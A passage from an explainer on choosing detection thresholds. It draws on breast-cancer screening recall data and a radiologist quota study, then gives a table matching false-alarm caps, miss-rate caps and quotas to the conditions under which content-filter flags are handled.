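The recall rate can fall without lowering detection if radiologists get better at telling cancers from harmless findings, or if the rate was too high before. The *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* reports that the recall rate at later screens fell by an average of 5% a year between 2002 and 2016, which would roughly halve it. The detection rate at those screens held steady, so precision rose. At first screens, where the recall rate fell more slowly, the share of cancers the programme caught declined by about 1.3% a year.

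Forcing radiologists to recall fewer women had a much worse effect in a laboratory. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019), five radiologists read the same 200 cases, including 20 cancers, three times, at least two months apart.

| Limit on recalls | Median catch rate | Median false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% |
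| 30 cases (15%) | 65% | 8% |
| 20 cases (10%) | 55% | 5% |

A perfect reader could have recalled all 20 cancers under the strictest limit. The radiologists typically found 11, five fewer than with no limit, and raised about 25 fewer false alarms. They therefore avoided five false alarms for each additional cancer missed, a far worse trade-off than in the Dutch estimates. However, cancer was much more common than in real screening, the radiologists had no earlier X-rays for comparison, and no patient's care depended on their decisions. With only five readers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is what one would expect when a quota raises a threshold.

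### Matching the rule to the conditions

The table gives a starting point for choosing a rule. In it, "enough" harmful examples means enough to certify the miss rate at the chosen target (at least 59 for a 5% cap). Where flags go to reviewers, some random checks of unflagged traffic are also needed, whichever row applies.

| Who bears a false alarm? | Are there enough harmful examples? | Can prevalence jump? | Can capacity grow? | Suitable rule |
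|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user whose request the filter blocks | No | Yes or no | Not relevant | Cap on the false-alarm rate, with a frozen threshold |
| A user, where a miss could be catastrophic | Yes | Yes or no | Not relevant | Cap on the miss rate, with a second stage to clear false alarms |
| The operator, who pays for a second classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cap on the first stage's miss rate, with an alarm on the escalation rate |
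| Reviewers | No | No | No | Quota |
| Reviewers | No | Yes | Yes | Cap on the false-alarm rate, with an alarm when flags exceed capacity |
| Reviewers | No | Yes | No | Quota, with a plan to restrict the service if the threshold climbs |
| Reviewers | Yes, along with current estimates of prevalence | Yes | Yes | Cost-based threshold, or a precision floor if nobody can agree on costs |
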